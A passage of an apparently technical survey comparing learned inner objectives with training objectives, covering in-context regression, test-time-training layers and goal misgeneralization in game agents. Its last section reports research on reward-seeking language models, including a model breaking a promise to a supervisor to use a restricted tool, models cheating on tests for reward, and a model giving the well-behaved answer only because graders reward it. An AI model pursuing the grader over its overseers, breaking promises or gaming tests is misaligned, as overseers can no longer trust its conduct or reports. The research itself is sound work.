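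A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $y=wx$, with independent inputs of mean zero and variance 1. Least squares on all neighboring pairs gives a slope of

$$\frac{w}{1+w^2}$$

on a long prompt, because the false pairs add $w^2$ to the denominator and nothing on average to the numerator. If $w=1$, the prediction is half of what it should be. Unlike the one-fifth error, this one remains even if the model fully minimizes its inner objective, since the change of task has moved the minimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a learned separator token to the prompt, and reduced it further by adding a learned prefix.

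### Noise, softmax and the cost of depth

Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) later extended the analysis of single layers to noisy sequences in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*. They study $x_t=wx_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, where $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and differs between sequences. The variance of $x_t$ settles at $\sigma^2/(1-w^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the noise variance, so the task itself determines the input distribution. They prove that the worst-case error of a simplified linear attention layer does not shrink to zero as sequences get longer.

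The paper's loss formula shows why. The layer is exact for a given $w$ only if an expression linear in $w$ equals $w(1-w^2)/\sigma^2$, and a straight line can meet this curve at no more than two positive values of $w$. In contrast, the paper constructs a transformer whose depth grows like $\log T$ and whose error falls like $(\log T)/T$, but it does not show that training would produce this transformer.

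*Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a stable noisy process in which each value depends linearly on the last $p$ values, the gap between one layer of linear attention and the best linear predictor is positive at every context length $n$ but can shrink like $1/n$. This is compatible with the result above because the paper chooses the layer's weights for one particular process. The input covariance is then fixed, and the weights can correct for it.

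Zheng and colleagues suggested softmax attention, more heads and more layers as possible remedies. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (Barnfield, Sen and Sur, 2026) shows that softmax attention and more heads are not enough in a related regression problem, where the amount of variation in the inputs differs between prompts. No single attention layer, linear or softmax, reaches the optimal prediction, regardless of its weights or number of heads. In this setting, a softmax head makes the same predictions as a linear one when the prompt is infinitely long. A deeper model that feeds the raw inputs into every layer does reach the optimum when trained, in the limit of many layers and long prompts.

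Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, obtain a similar result for long sequences of dependent data. A softmax head can implement one gradient step, which omits the inverse of the input covariance used in least squares, and stacked heads can remove this difference. This result too is a construction, so it doesn't show that training finds these weights.

Extra layers can increase the error when the data shift. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, find that if all training prompts have the same input covariance, extra layers bring no benefit on long prompts, because the first step already reaches the minimum. But if the covariance changes at test time, each layer applies the same unsuitable step. Their formula implies that doubling the size of the inputs, which in Case 3 gave one layer a squared error of nine times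 the signal, gives two layers a squared error of 81 times the signal. If the covariance instead varies in direction between training prompts, the model learns a general form of gradient descent, and depth helps even with unlimited context.

The required depth depends on how much the covariance varies. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) considers prompts in which the input variance in each direction can be anywhere between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To predict accurately on all of them, linear layers that leave the inputs unchanged need a depth of order $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$, and more general layers need order $\log(\beta/\alpha)$. The paper also shows that a deep model can have zero training loss and still fail after a tiny distribution shift.

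In the turning-hands example, if every hand in training has length 1 or 2, two gradient steps with step sizes 1 and $\tfrac14$ give perfect predictions on long sequences. For a hand of length 3, the same steps give a squared error of 100 times the signal. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that looped transformers, which use the same weights in every layer, avoid this fragility if the training prompts include enough inputs with large variance. A looped model cannot give each layer a step size suited to one length, so it has to learn a step that works across the whole range.

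## Case 6: layers built to minimize their own loss while reading

Engineers write the inner objective of a test-time-training layer into its code, whereas in Cases 3 to 5 researchers inferred the inner objective from what a trained model computed. The layer computes a loss on the tokens it reads and takes gradient steps to reduce that loss, both during training and afterwards. Researchers can therefore add inner steps, reverse them or switch them off, and measure the effect on the outer loss.

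### How the layers work

A standard attention layer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so each new token takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li et al., 2024) replaces this growing list with a small model $f$ of fixed size. Its weights $W$ store what the layer has read. They are called fast weights because they change while the network reads, whereas the rest of the network stays fixed after training.

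As in attention, each token's vector $x_t$ yields a key $k_t=\theta_K x_t$, a value $v_t=\theta_V x_t$ and a query $q_t=\theta_Q x_t$. The inner loss measures how badly $f$ predicts the value from the key:

$$\ell_t(W)=\lVert f(k_t;W)-v_t\rVert^2 .$$

The layer takes a gradient step, $W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\nabla\ell_t(W_{t-1})$, and then outputs $f(q_t;W_t)$. Researchers usually interpret the gradient step as storing the link between key and value, and the output as retrieving the value with the query.

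The outer weights include the matrices $\theta_K$, $\theta_V$ and $\theta_Q$, the starting value $W_0$ and, in many versions, the step size. Training adjusts them to lower the next-token loss by differentiating through the inner steps, so it also determines what the small model predicts and what input it uses.

Sun and colleagues checked that the layers reduce their inner loss. In early layers of a network with 125 million weights, one gradient step lowered the loss on the current token, and the updated weights' advantage over the starting weights grew along the sequence.

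A layer with linear $f$ and $W_0 = 0$ that computes every gradient at $W_0$ is the linear attention from the opening section. Sun and colleagues started from this case and improved it step by step, measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. The largest single improvement, from 14.05 to 12.35, came from recomputing the gradient at the current fast weights every 16 tokens, so that each step could depend on what the layer had already stored.

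### Lower inner loss, worse predictions

If these layers work by storing associations, storing them more accurately should help, or at least do no harm. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two designs. One was LaCT, used in a language model with 760 million weights and in a model that renders scenes from new viewpoints. The other was ViTTT, an image classifier from *ViT³* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025).

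The first experiment increased the number of inner gradient steps in trained LaCT models and changed nothing else. The inner loss fell, but performance got steadily worse on both tasks.

Next they reversed the inner gradient, so every step raised the inner loss. They retrained these models from scratch, which let the outer weights adapt. In another experiment, they used the key instead of the query when reading from the fast weights.

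| Version | Language (perplexity, lower is better) | New viewpoints (image fidelity in dB, higher is better) | Image classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Inner gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The models trained with gradient ascent did about as well as the standard ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the layers do not memorize associations between keys and values.

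LaCT and ViTTT use the negative dot product $-\langle f(k),v\rangle$ as the inner loss instead of the squared error. This loss decreases as the output moves in the direction of the value. For a linear $f$ it generally has no minimum, because doubling weights that give a negative loss makes the loss twice as negative. In that case there is no unrestricted inner minimizer to compare with the outer one, and the layer's output depends on the direction and size of its steps. LaCT also normalizes its fast weights after each step, which keeps them bounded.

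### An example with one stored number

All of this can happen even with a squared error, as an invented example shows. Suppose the outer loss is lowest when the layer stores the number 1. The key is 1, the fast weight $w$ starts at 0, the inner loss is $\tfrac12(w-v)^2$ and the step size is 0.5, so one step moves $w$ halfway to the value $v$. Outer training can adjust $v$, and it will set $v$ to 2 so that one step brings $w$ to 1.

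| Inner procedure | Value $v$ | Result $w$ | Inner squared error $(w-v)^2$ | Outer squared error $(w-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, as in training | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two steps | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Steps until convergence | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One ascent step, same outer weights | 2 | $-1$ | 9 | 4 |
| One ascent step, retrained | $-2$ | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The inner minimizer is 2 and the right answer is 1, but the layer makes no error because training placed the minimizer so that a single step lands on the answer. In Case 5, one step toward least squares left a large error because directions with different curvature needed different corrections. This example has only one direction, so a single correction is enough.

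Liu and colleagues similarly argue that extra steps do harm because they turn the layer into a different operation from the one the outer weights were trained with. An experiment by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained image classifiers with one, two or three inner passes over the keys and values, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9% to 79.1% and 79.2%. With four passes, training diverged. More inner optimization can thus help if the outer weights are trained with it. The harm from adding steps after training is only weak evidence that the layer doesn't store associations, because it could equally occur in a layer that does.

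### The proof that the layers are linear attention

Liu and colleagues propose another description of these layers and prove that it is exact. They assume that the small model ends in a linear layer without a bias, so $f(x)=W h(x)$, where $h$ stands for everything before that last layer. Let $g_i$ be the negative derivative of the inner loss with respect to the output of $f$ at token $i$, multiplied by the step size. By the chain rule, one gradient step adds $g_i\,h_i(k_i)^\top$ to $W$. The subscript on $h_i$ is needed because the inner steps may change the earlier layers too. After $t$ tokens, the output is

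$$z_t=W_0\,h_{t+1}(q_t)+\sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i\,\big(h_i(k_i)^\top h_{t+1}(q_t)\big).$$

Apart from the first term, this is a sum of vectors $g_i$ weighted by dot products, which is the form of linear attention. The $g_i$ act as values, the $h_i(k_i)$ as keys and $h_{t+1}(q_t)$ as the query. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, only changes the weight on each $g_i$.

For the dot-product loss, $g_i$ is $\eta v_i$. Gradient ascent flips its sign, and outer training can undo this by learning values with the opposite sign. Replacing the query with the key need not hurt much either, because $h$ changes between storing and reading, so the same vector can still serve as both key and query.

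Liu and colleagues then simplified the layers one component at a time. Updating only the last layer of the small model improved the perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Removing everything else that distinguished LaCT from ordinary linear attention raised it to 16.80. With the same simplifications, the image classifier's accuracy was 79.54%, slightly above the original. Most of the layers' extra components therefore add little to these models.

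The theorem doesn't show that nothing is being learned, though. Its derivation needs only gradient descent on a final linear layer. The same formula, starting weights plus a sum of such products, therefore describes the last layer of any network after ordinary training, which does involve learning. With a squared error, $g_i$ is proportional to $v_i-f(k_i)$, the error of the current prediction, so the "values" in the attention formula depend on everything the layer has read so far. The formula fits both a memory that only adds and one that corrects itself.

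### Why ascent can work as well as descent

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, October 2026) proved that the ascent result has a simple explanation when the inner loss is a dot product. If the network reads the layer through a matrix $P$, the layer contributes $P\,W h(q)$. We can compare a model that uses ascent with an otherwise identical model that uses descent and starts from $-W_0$ and $-P$.

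The gradient with respect to $W$ is $-v\,h(k)^\top$, which does not depend on $W$. The two models therefore move $W$ by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the two copies of $W$ remain exact negatives of each other. The gradient for the parameters inside $h$ is proportional to $W$, so it has the opposite sign in the second model. That model also steps in the opposite direction, so the signs cancel and $h$ remains identical in both models. The minus signs of $W$ and $P$ also cancel when the network reads the layer.

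So for every ascent model of this kind, there is a descent model with the same output on every input. Retraining with ascent therefore searches the same set of functions, and we should expect similar performance whether or not the layer stores associations. An ascent model could store $-v$ and reverse the sign when reading it back.

The symmetry does not guarantee that two training runs will find matching solutions, and some components, such as a fixed bias, can break it. In ViTTT's code, the ascent option reverses only one of the two branches of the small model, so the argument applies to that branch alone. Hu also notes that the result does not address all of Liu and colleagues' observations.

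The symmetry also fails for squared error. With a linear $f$ and the loss $\tfrac12\lVert Wk-v\rVert^2$, a gradient step changes $W$ by

$$\eta\,v k^\top-\eta\,(Wk)\,k^\top .$$

The second term subtracts the memory's current prediction for this key. This update, the delta rule, lets a new value displace an old one. Suppose a key of length 1 appears first with an old value and later with a new one, the memory starts at zero, and the step size is 0.5. The delta rule leaves 0.25 of the old value and 0.5 of the new. The dot-product loss has no subtraction, so it leaves 0.5 of each. Ascent on the squared error amplifies what the memory already stores, leaving 0.75 of the old value and 0.5 of the new after a change of sign. Changing signs in the outer weights cannot correct that ratio.

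Hu trained a small eight-class classifier from scratch, using plain squared error, with either gradient descent or gradient ascent as the inner update. Over three runs, descent reached 79.5% accuracy and ascent 70.4%. Outer training compensated for most but not all of the damage from ascent. This was a single small configuration, so we can't infer from it how large the difference would be in a language model.

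### Interventions on trained language models

Hu also tested language models that Sun and colleagues had released. Their inner loss is the squared error between the target and the prediction after LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to mean zero and variance one, then multiplies each channel by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Changing the magnitude of the raw prediction therefore hardly changes the loss. As a result, when all gains are equal and the offsets are zero, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction almost vanishes.

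The models start out this way, but by the end of training the gains differ between channels. In three trained models, the norm of the prediction-based part averaged 25% to 32% of the norm of the whole gradient. Outer training had changed the inner loss enough to bring back a term that was almost absent at the start.

To measure how much the models depend on this term, Hu changed the inner updates and kept all outer weights fixed. The table gives perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

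| Inner update | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Prediction removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction removed, step size matched | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

Freezing the fast weights raises perplexity more than fourfold, so these models rely heavily on their inner updates. Removing the prediction raises perplexity by about 3%. The increase is almost the same when each token's update is rescaled to its original size, so smaller updates are not the main cause.

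The 3% figure may understate how much the models can correct what they have stored. The remaining part of the gradient still depends on the fast weights through LayerNorm. The test also used only one novel, which the models may have seen in training, and it included no facts that change partway through. The fourfold increase does not measure the benefit of having such a layer, because a network trained without inner updates would have learned to do without them.

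Reversing the sign destroys these models, whereas Liu and colleagues' ascent models performed well. The experiments differ in two ways: Hu did not retrain, and Hu's models use a squared error instead of a dot product. In the stored-number example, the lack of retraining alone raises the outer error from 0 to 4.

### Changing the inner loss

If only the position of the inner minimum mattered, losses with the same minimum should produce equally good models. *Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained language models that differed only in their inner loss. Han and colleagues had made a similar comparison for image classifiers.

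| Inner loss | Outer loss, 160 million weights | Outer loss, 410 million weights | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3.0380 | 2.7949 | 79.2% |
| Dot product | 3.0383 | 2.7938 | 78.9% |
| Root mean squared error | 3.0658 | 2.8041 | 78.8% |
| Absolute error | 3.2665 | 2.9727 | 76.5% |

In the language models, squared error and the dot product gave almost the same outer loss when used as the inner loss, even though the dot product has no minimum. With 1.45 billion weights and ten times as much training data, the outer losses were still close, at 2.319 and 2.315.

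The root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error, so on any batch of tokens the two rank all possible fast weights in the same order. This is the strongest kind of match on the same data that the opening section defines. Yet the root error gives a higher outer loss than the dot product, which ranks the fast weights differently, because the layer takes only one step per batch. Tang and colleagues point out that the loss affects this step only through its gradient, and the root error divides the gradient by the size of the total error, so a large error no longer produces a larger update.

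The absolute error does worst, despite having a good minimizer. Han and colleagues trace the problem to outer training, which adjusts the matrix $\theta_V$ according to how a small change in a value would alter the inner step. The gradient of the absolute error contains only the sign of each error, and a small change in the value almost never flips a sign. As a result, $\theta_V$ receives almost no signal through the inner step, and outer training can't tune the surrogate.

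Forgetting made far more difference than the choice between the two best inner losses. When Tang and colleagues added a decay that gradually shrinks old contents, the smaller model's outer loss fell by 0.16 with either inner loss. Decay gives a layer another way to remove outdated values, which may be one reason the subtraction in the squared-error update adds so little.

Even two small models that compute the same function and have the same inner loss can update differently. If a small model has two linear layers in a row, multiplying the first by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function and its inner loss unchanged, but the next gradient step generally changes the function in a different way. Tang and colleagues use this to explain why deeper small models are hard to train. Replacing one linear layer with two raised the outer loss from 3.038 to 3.127.

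### Solving the inner problem exactly

The layers so far take one or a few steps on their inner loss. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MESANET*, built a layer that minimizes it fully at every token. The objective is a penalized least-squares problem over everything read so far,

$$\mathcal L_t(\Phi)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\zeta_{ti}\,\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top\big),$$

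where $\Phi$ is the matrix of fast weights, $\Lambda$ sets the penalty and the factor $\zeta_{ti}$, between 0 and 1, makes older tokens count less. Leaving out a further factor for the strength of each token, the output is

$$\Phi_t\,q_t=G_t\,(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t,\qquad G_t=\sum_i\zeta_{ti}\,v_ik_i^\top,\qquad H_t=\sum_i\zeta_{ti}\,k_ik_i^\top .$$

The layer stores only the two matrices $G_t$ and $H_t$, so its memory does not grow with the text. It finds the solution with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations in repeated steps. With zero steps, the layer reduces to linear attention with forgetting.

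This design computes $H_t$ from the text, so it avoids the rescaling error of Case 3, where the layer used a matrix fixed in training. If all keys and queries become $c$ times as large, $G_t$ and $q_t$ scale by a factor of $c$ and $H_t$ by $c^2$, so the output stays the same as long as the penalty is small.

von Oswald and colleagues trained language models with a billion weights that differed only in this type of layer. On held-out text, MesaNet reached a perplexity of 10.83. Linear attention with forgetting reached 10.99, and Gated DeltaNet, which takes one delta-rule step per token and also forgets, reached 10.89. Solving the inner problem exactly thus lowered perplexity by about 1.5% compared with not solving it at all, at the price of more computation. On tasks that require recalling information from the prompt, MesaNet scored 41.8%, Gated DeltaNet 39.5% and a standard transformer 52.3%.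 The exact minimizer is still a matrix of fixed size, which can't hold everything in a long text.

MesaNet was trained with 30 solver steps per token. Using fewer steps after training made predictions worse, especially late in the text, where some of the systems of equations become harder to solve. In this layer, solving the inner problem less completely goes with a higher outer loss, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues saw. We would expect both results if the outer weights suit the inner procedure they were trained with.

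MesaNet shows that the number of solver steps does not have to stay the same. When the solver stopped as soon as its error fell below a small threshold, it took only about nine steps on average and performance matched that of a 30-step solver. A layer trained to output its inner minimizer works as long as it gets close to that minimizer, regardless of the method. The remaining solver error is therefore a useful warning sign, unlike LaCT's inner loss.

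### Using the outer loss as the inner loss

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, removed the separate key-value loss. Their model takes gradient steps on its own next-token loss as it reads. If $\ell_t(W)$ is the loss on token $t$ when the fast weights are $W$, the outer loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal L(W_0)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_{t-1}).$$

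The model predicts each token before learning from it, so the inner loss measured before an update is the outer loss on that token. (In practice the model updates once per thousand tokens, and it uses attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens to cover the gap.)

The inner and outer problems differ even when they use the same formula, because an inner step lowers the loss on tokens that the model has already read, whereas the outer loss depends on the tokens that come next. Whether an inner step improves predictions of later tokens depends on the starting weights $W_0$. Tandon and colleagues show this with a small model that has no attention, so its fast weights are its only memory. They used the same inner loss with two ways of training $W_0$. Inner updates helped only slightly when $W_0$ was trained in the usual way, as if the weights would never change again. The model did almost as well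 as one with full attention when they instead trained $W_0$ on the loss above, by differentiating through the updates.

They also measured the effect of swapping the loss in models with 760 million weights. The outer loss was 2.827 for a baseline without inner updates, 2.819 for a simplified key-value version, and 2.806 when the next-token loss replaced the key-value loss. The swap lowered the outer loss by 0.013, compared with the key-value version's improvement of 0.008 over the baseline, but 0.013 is only about 1.3% in perplexity.

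Two later designs move partway in this direction. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) keeps a loss inside each layer but includes information about future tokens in its target, on the grounds that reconstructing the current token is poor training for a model that has to predict the next one. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the network's internal state at the next position as its target.

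At 3 billion weights, the end-to-end model kept a lower loss than full attention at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind as the context grew. It also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Its main drawback was slow training, which took 3.4 times as long at 8,000 tokens.

The end-to-end model was very poor at retrieving a specific detail. When a pass key was hidden in a text of 128,000 tokens, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and the end-to-end model 6%. A pass key is only a few tokens long, so forgetting it barely affects the average next-token loss. The inner and outer objectives agree here, but both give little weight to recalling such details, which a user may want.

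### What the inner loss reveals about the outer loss

In the end-to-end design, we can read the outer loss from the inner loss if we measure it before each update. We can't do this with a key-value loss, because its level is partly arbitrary. If a linear small model starts from zero, halving all its target values and doubling the matrix applied to its output cuts the inner squared error to a quarter without changing the network's predictions. If $\theta_V$ were zero, the inner loss would be zero and the layer would store nothing. We therefore can't tell which of two trained networks predicts better by comparing their key-value losses.

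Within one trained network, a change in the key-value loss can indicate that the layer is no longer doing the computation it was trained to do. Whether a lower loss is a good sign depends on how close the layer came to minimizing that loss during training. It is a good sign for a MesaNet whose solver stopped too early, but a bad sign for a LaCT model that takes more steps than it did in training.

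Measuring the outer loss after changing the inner procedure is more informative, but the result depends on whether the outer weights are then retrained. Hu kept the weights frozen, which tests what one particular network relies on, and found that a trained network can depend heavily on the direction of its inner steps. Liu and colleagues retrained their models, which tests what networks of that design need, and found that with a dot-product loss, a network can learn to use either direction.

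## Case 7: agents trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it collects. The outer loss is the negative of the expected total reward. Nobody can write down the agent's inner objective, as they can for a test-time-training layer, so researchers infer it from the agent's behavior.

### A coin at the end of every level

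*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard demonstration that such an inference can go wrong, an experiment with small game-playing agents. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place the agent could reach.

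The trained agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent remains capable in the new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something else. An agent that could no longer jump would also earn little reward, but that would be a failure of capability.

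*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the experiment. An agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random coins. Agents can also hit the coin in passing, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior at test time. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits 55.50% of randomly placed ones, going right and seeking the coin earned different rewards in only about 0.9% of all training levels.

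### Two rewards with the same training run

Let $R$ be the reward for touching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right end. On the training levels, the coin is at the right end, so an agent that gets one reward gets the other at the same moment. Every policy therefore earns the same total under $R$ and $R'$, and the two objectives rank all policies identically on those levels.

Suppose we run the training program twice from the same random seed, once with each reward. The program receives the same rewards in both runs, so it makes the same updates and produces identical weights. If the agent runs past a misplaced coin, it fails by the first reward and succeeds by the second, although it is the same agent. More levels of the same kind or a better training algorithm would not change this, because the data is the same whichever reward the designers had in mind.

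An observer who watches the finished agent has the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues describe the inference with Bayes' rule. If $\tau$ is the agent's observed path through a level, $p(\tau\mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would take that path, and $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of that goal, then

$$\frac{\eta(R\mid\tau)}{\eta(R'\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid R)}{p(\tau\mid R')}\cdot\frac{\eta(R)}{\eta(R')}.$$

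On the training levels, each path is equally likely under either goal, so the first factor is 1 and the observer's odds don't change. A level with a misplaced coin can change them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coin-seeking agent leaves the coin behind in 5% of such levels and an agent that goes right does so in 95%. Each time the observed agent leaves the coin behind, the odds that its goal is to go right increase by a factor of 19.

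A shift distinguishes the two goals only if it puts the coin somewhere that an agent heading for the end would miss. New backgrounds, different enemies and harder jumps leave the coin at the end, so they test only the agent's skill. Moving the coin to a spot on the agent's usual route doesn't distinguish the goals either, because an agent heading for the end would still collect it.

### What breaks the tie

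The same problem occurs in linear regression when two inputs always move together, where we can work out which solution training reaches. In this invented example, the correct output is $y=x_1$, and a second input, $x_2$, always equals $3x_1$ during training. A linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ fits perfectly whenever $w_1+3w_2=1$. Gradient descent from zero can only move the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so it stops at $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.3$. The model gets 90% of its prediction from $x_2$, the wrong input, because its values are larger.

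If the two inputs become independent at test time but keep their variances, the mean squared error is 1.62 times the variance of $y$. Always predicting zero would give an error equal to the variance of $y$. If the inputs are independent in even a small share of the training examples, the only perfect fit is $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$. With a smaller share, gradient descent takes longer to reach the same solution.

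Nobody has an equally exact account of the tie-break for a deep network playing a game. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor proxies that use simpler features or give feedback more often than the real reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in over 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents' goals generalize, which loosely resembles the tie-break in favor of the input with larger values.

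In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent pursued the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It therefore usually followed the original target's color over its shape. This isn't clearly a mistake. The reward was for reaching a yellow line, and the new mazes had none, so the designers' objective doesn't determine which object is right. In Cases 1 and 2, by contrast, the target was always defined on the new data, even when the surrogate missed it.

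A proxy can also be a useful step toward the reward. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, and opening a chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

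The amount of variation needed to separate a goal from its proxy differs between environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the CoinRun result, found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels produced agents that could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where the reward was cheese near the upper right corner, and they had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before the agents stopped relying on location.

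### A proxy that fits every training environment

When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program or another model, scores its outputs. The model could learn to pursue whatever it believes the grader rewards, which is another possible proxy. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In a hand-picked example, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

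Moving the coin separated the two goals in CoinRun, but no new training environment can separate "do what the grader rewards" from the training reward, because the grader supplies that reward. A reward-seeker with accurate beliefs about the grader has an inner objective that matches the outer loss but may not match the intention behind it. If the grader makes a mistake, training favors the reward-seeker over a model that does what the designers meant. Once the reward-seeker is in use without a grader, its objective may no longer have a definite meaning.

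Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to look for reward-seeking, but models can act on beliefs they never write down. Højmark and colleagues designed evaluations to elicit reward-seeking. On these evaluations, two training checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

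Another way is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. A capable model may recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. It gave the well-behaved answer, but it did so to be rewarded, which is the motive the test was meant to detect.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

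Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and textbook pages, that describe a fictional world in which a grader prefers one style of code, and then finetuned a model on these documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so that the model cannot imitate a described behavior.

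Planting a single belief in a model gave results that were hard to interpret. A model that learns that graders like a certain style may conclude that users like it too and adopt the style to please users. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style.

The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another authority $D$ prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. With $R$ for how often a copy's output has the feature, the measure is

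$$\text{gap}=R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f).$$

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, $-1$ for one that always follows the other authority, and 0 for one that ignores both. Both copies get equal amounts of text about each authority, so any effect from the documents merely making the feature more noticeable should largely cancel out.

The features were matters of taste in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, fictional European regulations. Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favor of the grader trended upward during the run. Gaps between pairs of other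 authorities changed comparatively little, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

One evaluation tested a choice that matters more than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

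| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gaps are more informative than the rates. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its level before finetuning, probably because they all made honesty more salient. On the late checkpoint, documents about a grader that rewards completion left the rate at 87%, close to the original, as we would expect if the model already acted as though completion was what counted. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed the rate much more.

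Højmark and colleagues' summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in an evaluation where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

### How much the measurement can establish

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. That version's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a version of another model, Kimi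 K2.5, after similar training. This matched Redwood's impression that the Kimi version had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

A small gap is still ambiguous because on some evaluations the models seldom recalled the planted beliefs, and a model cannot act on a belief it doesn't recall, however much it cares about graders. A large gap could partly reflect some unnoticed difference between the documents about the two authorities. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents in length, number and tone, but accept that they cannot rule this out. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and the upward trend was stronger on some of these than on others.

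vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result as a course project. The model was Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell whether the cause lies in the model, its training or the replication. At a minimum, we shouldn't assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker.

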